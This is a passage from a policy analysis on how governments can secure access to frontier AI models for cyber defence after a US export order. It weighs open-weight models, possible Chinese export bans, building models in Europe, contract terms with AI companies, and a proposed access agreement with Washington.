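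AISI's figure covers only two models and one kind of task, so it may not hold for biology or for the next model from either company. It also compares release dates, so it leaves out the lead that developers' unreleased models have over public ones. METR put that lead at about two months on average in a May 2026 report that Pistillo cites. If the same lead holds for cyber tasks, open models trail the best existing ones by six to nine months.

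Open models compare better, however, for a government that gets restricted models late. If open models reach the level of Mythos 5 four to seven months after its launch, ENISA's three-month wait used up between two-fifths and three-quarters of Mythos 5's lead over them.

The main weakness of an open model for defence is that attackers get it on the same day. The first users of Mythos had months to repair flaws before criminals had anything similar, but nobody gets that head start with GLM-5.2. A defender still has some advantages, such as the source code of its own systems and the right to change them. To use these, it needs staff who can run the model, check what it finds and install repairs quickly. It also needs hardware, though perhaps less than for a closed model. Solicitors Journal notes that open models often beat larger closed ones on standard tests, usually several months later,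 and need much less hardware.

### Possible Chinese export limits

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and Beijing may stop companies from releasing the best ones. A summer column in Business Standard relayed reports that China's commerce ministry had met with large technology companies to consider restrictions on their most capable models, including export bans. Chinese legal scholars had also worked on an AI security law that could limit frontier models to the domestic market or keep them from the public. These are second-hand reports of discussions, and it is unclear whether a ban would cover weights that anyone can download for free.

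According to the column, this may be a change of course. China had used cheap models to extend its economic influence, and a ban would reduce that influence. Beijing might accept the loss because it fears that foreign governments would use the models against it, the same concern Washington cited in June.

A ban would not affect copies that foreigners already hold. A Polish agency that had downloaded DeepSeek V4-Pro could keep using it, but it would fall behind newer models. At AISI's February rate, a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of tasks the best closed models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7)). The agency's copy would improve only if its own engineers gave it better tools or trained it further. An agency that wants open models as a backup should therefore keep copies of the weights and the software that runs them, test them regularly and look for suppliers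 in more than one country.

Using a Chinese model also carries a diplomatic risk, because the State Department has reportedly warned partners that join Chinese AI initiatives. Downloading a model is different from joining an initiative, but a ministry that builds its cyber defence on a Chinese model may still have to explain its choice to the US government.

### Building models at home

A government with its own model would not need anyone's permission to use it. Several countries outside the United States and China already have companies or institutes that train large models, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. None of them makes a model like Mythos, and according to the Business Standard column, Mistral, Europe's leading developer, had lost a lot of ground in 2026.

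In early June the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, a few days before the American export order seemed to confirm the need for it. According to Solicitors Journal, the proposal would support AI research, particularly in cybersecurity, and expand data centres in the EU, with money from existing EU programmes, member states and private investors. It would also steer public bodies, and perhaps some private buyers, towards European cloud providers. The journal doubts whether the EU can still create a thriving industry with laws and subsidies. Britain has a fund that invests in British AI start-ups.

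Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the US export rule of January 2025, would take about 29,000 AI chips running for 100 days. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of it, which gives about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations per chip over the 100 days. Ten times as much training would take 290,000 chips in the same time. These are rough figures for a single successful run. A developer also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and serving the finished model to users.

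Public programmes have worked on a smaller scale. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the American threshold. Apertus shows that a small country can train a respectable model openly, though it was never meant to compete with Mythos.

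The EU as a whole could afford 29,000 chips, and probably 290,000. Getting the engineers and experience would be harder, as would paying for a new model every few months, which it would need to do because last year's model is of limited use in cybersecurity. The EU would also depend on the United States for chips, since American companies design most of them. This dependence is less immediate than relying on access to American models. If Washington blocked chip sales, the chips already in European data centres would keep working, whereas an order to Anthropic can cut off a foreign agency within hours.

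European data centres would be useful even if Europe never catches up in frontier AI. They could run open-weight models for ministries that lack the hardware, at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. That is probably the most practical thing the proposed law could achieve in the next few years.

A European equivalent of Mythos would also create the same dispute over access. Its maker would have to decide who could use it, and its home government might want its own systems repaired first. France might readily share it with Germany, but Kenya and Nepal would be no closer to getting a model.

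### Contracts with the companies

Governments that want American models can at least ask for better terms. Standard contracts put most of the risk on the customer. According to an analysis by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, cited in Solicitors Journal, many AI companies can end the contract whenever they like and suspend the service where the law requires it. Some can also change the list of countries they serve during the contract.

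Large customers can negotiate their contracts, and the journal suggests that they ask for notice of a suspension, a duty on the company to try to overcome it, and a quick return to service once the law allows. A customer could leave without penalty if the model becomes unavailable, or pay less if the company substitutes a weaker one. The company would also have to find out whether its model needs an export licence and, if so, apply for one. In return, the customer would promise to follow the licence's conditions.

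These terms cost little and are worth having, and a group of European agencies buying together could probably get them. But the terms would have made little difference in June, because Anthropic had no time to give useful notice and a refund would not have helped an agency find flaws in its tax system. No contract between a ministry and Anthropic can limit what the Commerce Department may do. Solicitors Journal therefore advises customers to avoid building a critical process around one model and to prepare a replacement in advance.

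### A clause that would have worked in June

Only an agreement with the US government could have kept foreign agencies connected during the June order. In plain words, it would have had to contain something like this:

1. The United States will let the company serve the public bodies listed in an annex, including their staff of any nationality, without a further licence.
2. It will judge requests to join the list by published criteria, such as the applicant's security and intended use, and give written reasons for a refusal within 30 days.
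3. It will give 90 days' notice before it removes a body from the list or narrows its access.
4. In an emergency it may suspend a listed body at once, but only on evidence that this body has misused the model or lost control of its account. The suspension ends after seven days unless experts from both governments agree to extend it.
5. A flaw in the safeguards of the public version is no reason to suspend a listed body.
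6. The United States will not ask the company informally to do what this agreement forbids it to order.
7. The company will keep listed bodies on separate accounts with verified users, so that it can continue to serve them if it has to disconnect everyone else.
8. Listed bodies will get each new version within 30 days of the first American organisations outside the company.

The fifth and seventh points matter most for the events of June. An ordinary emergency exception, such as one for "serious security concerns", would have let Washington suspend everyone's access because of the gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Even with a legal exemption for allies, Anthropic would have had to switch off their access because it could not tell its users apart by nationality, a problem that separate accounts would have solved.

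The sixth point covers requests to companies, the method Washington has used since June. An agreement that covered only orders would not have helped AISI in September. The eighth point would have given ENISA access to Mythos 5.1 by the start of October. To help AISI, the clause would also have to provide access before release and reserve time for both governments' tests.

Even with the clause, European hospitals and companies with an ordinary Fable 5 subscription would have lost access for 18 days, unless the annex included them too. A longer list protects more people, but it also gives Washington more reasons to refuse, because each added organization is another place from which a model could leak.

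### Why Washington might sign

The obvious objection is that no supplier state would accept such terms. A government cannot foresee what a model will be able to do next year, and a frightened government will want to act at once. Under the fourth point, an American president would have to leave a dangerous model with a foreign agency for 90 days because there was no evidence against that agency. If he refused, no court could easily make him comply. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress could still override it with a later law.

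No guarantee of access can be perfect, but the United States has accepted limits on its export controls before, when it got something in return. In 2024 the State Department exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from individual licences as part of AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. Both allies had first tightened their own export rules, and the United States kept a list of technologies that the exemption does not cover. The United States can withdraw the exemption, but it would have to do so openly, and this would do some harm to an alliance it values.

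Allies could make a similar offer for AI models. They could accept American security standards for every listed agency, including background checks and inspections, and promise not to pass on access. They could also report the flaws they find in American software to Washington first, so that their access helps US defenders too. Some allies have more to bargain with. Australia could offer sites for data centres. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States already wants European help with such supplies through Pax Silica.

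Governments can also use supplies to enforce the bargain. If one agreement covered both chip-making equipment and access to models, a country that lost access without the promised notice could suspend its own obligations. That would hurt both sides, and the Dutch would hesitate to do it over a two-week loss of access. Yet Washington would have more reason to keep the agreement, because it would lose more by breaking it than by breaking a standalone promise.

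As a modest first step, the Commerce Department could publish a standing exemption for named allied agencies in its regulations. The department could repeal the exemption, so it would guarantee less than an agreement. But the agencies would know they were exempt, and an official who wanted to cut them off would have to change a published rule or openly override it.

Countries with little to trade would need others to bargain for them. An agreement could admit any state that meets the same security standards, as some arms control treaties do, so that Kenya or Nepal could join without negotiating separately. The first members would have to insist on this at the start, when they also have the most to request for themselves.
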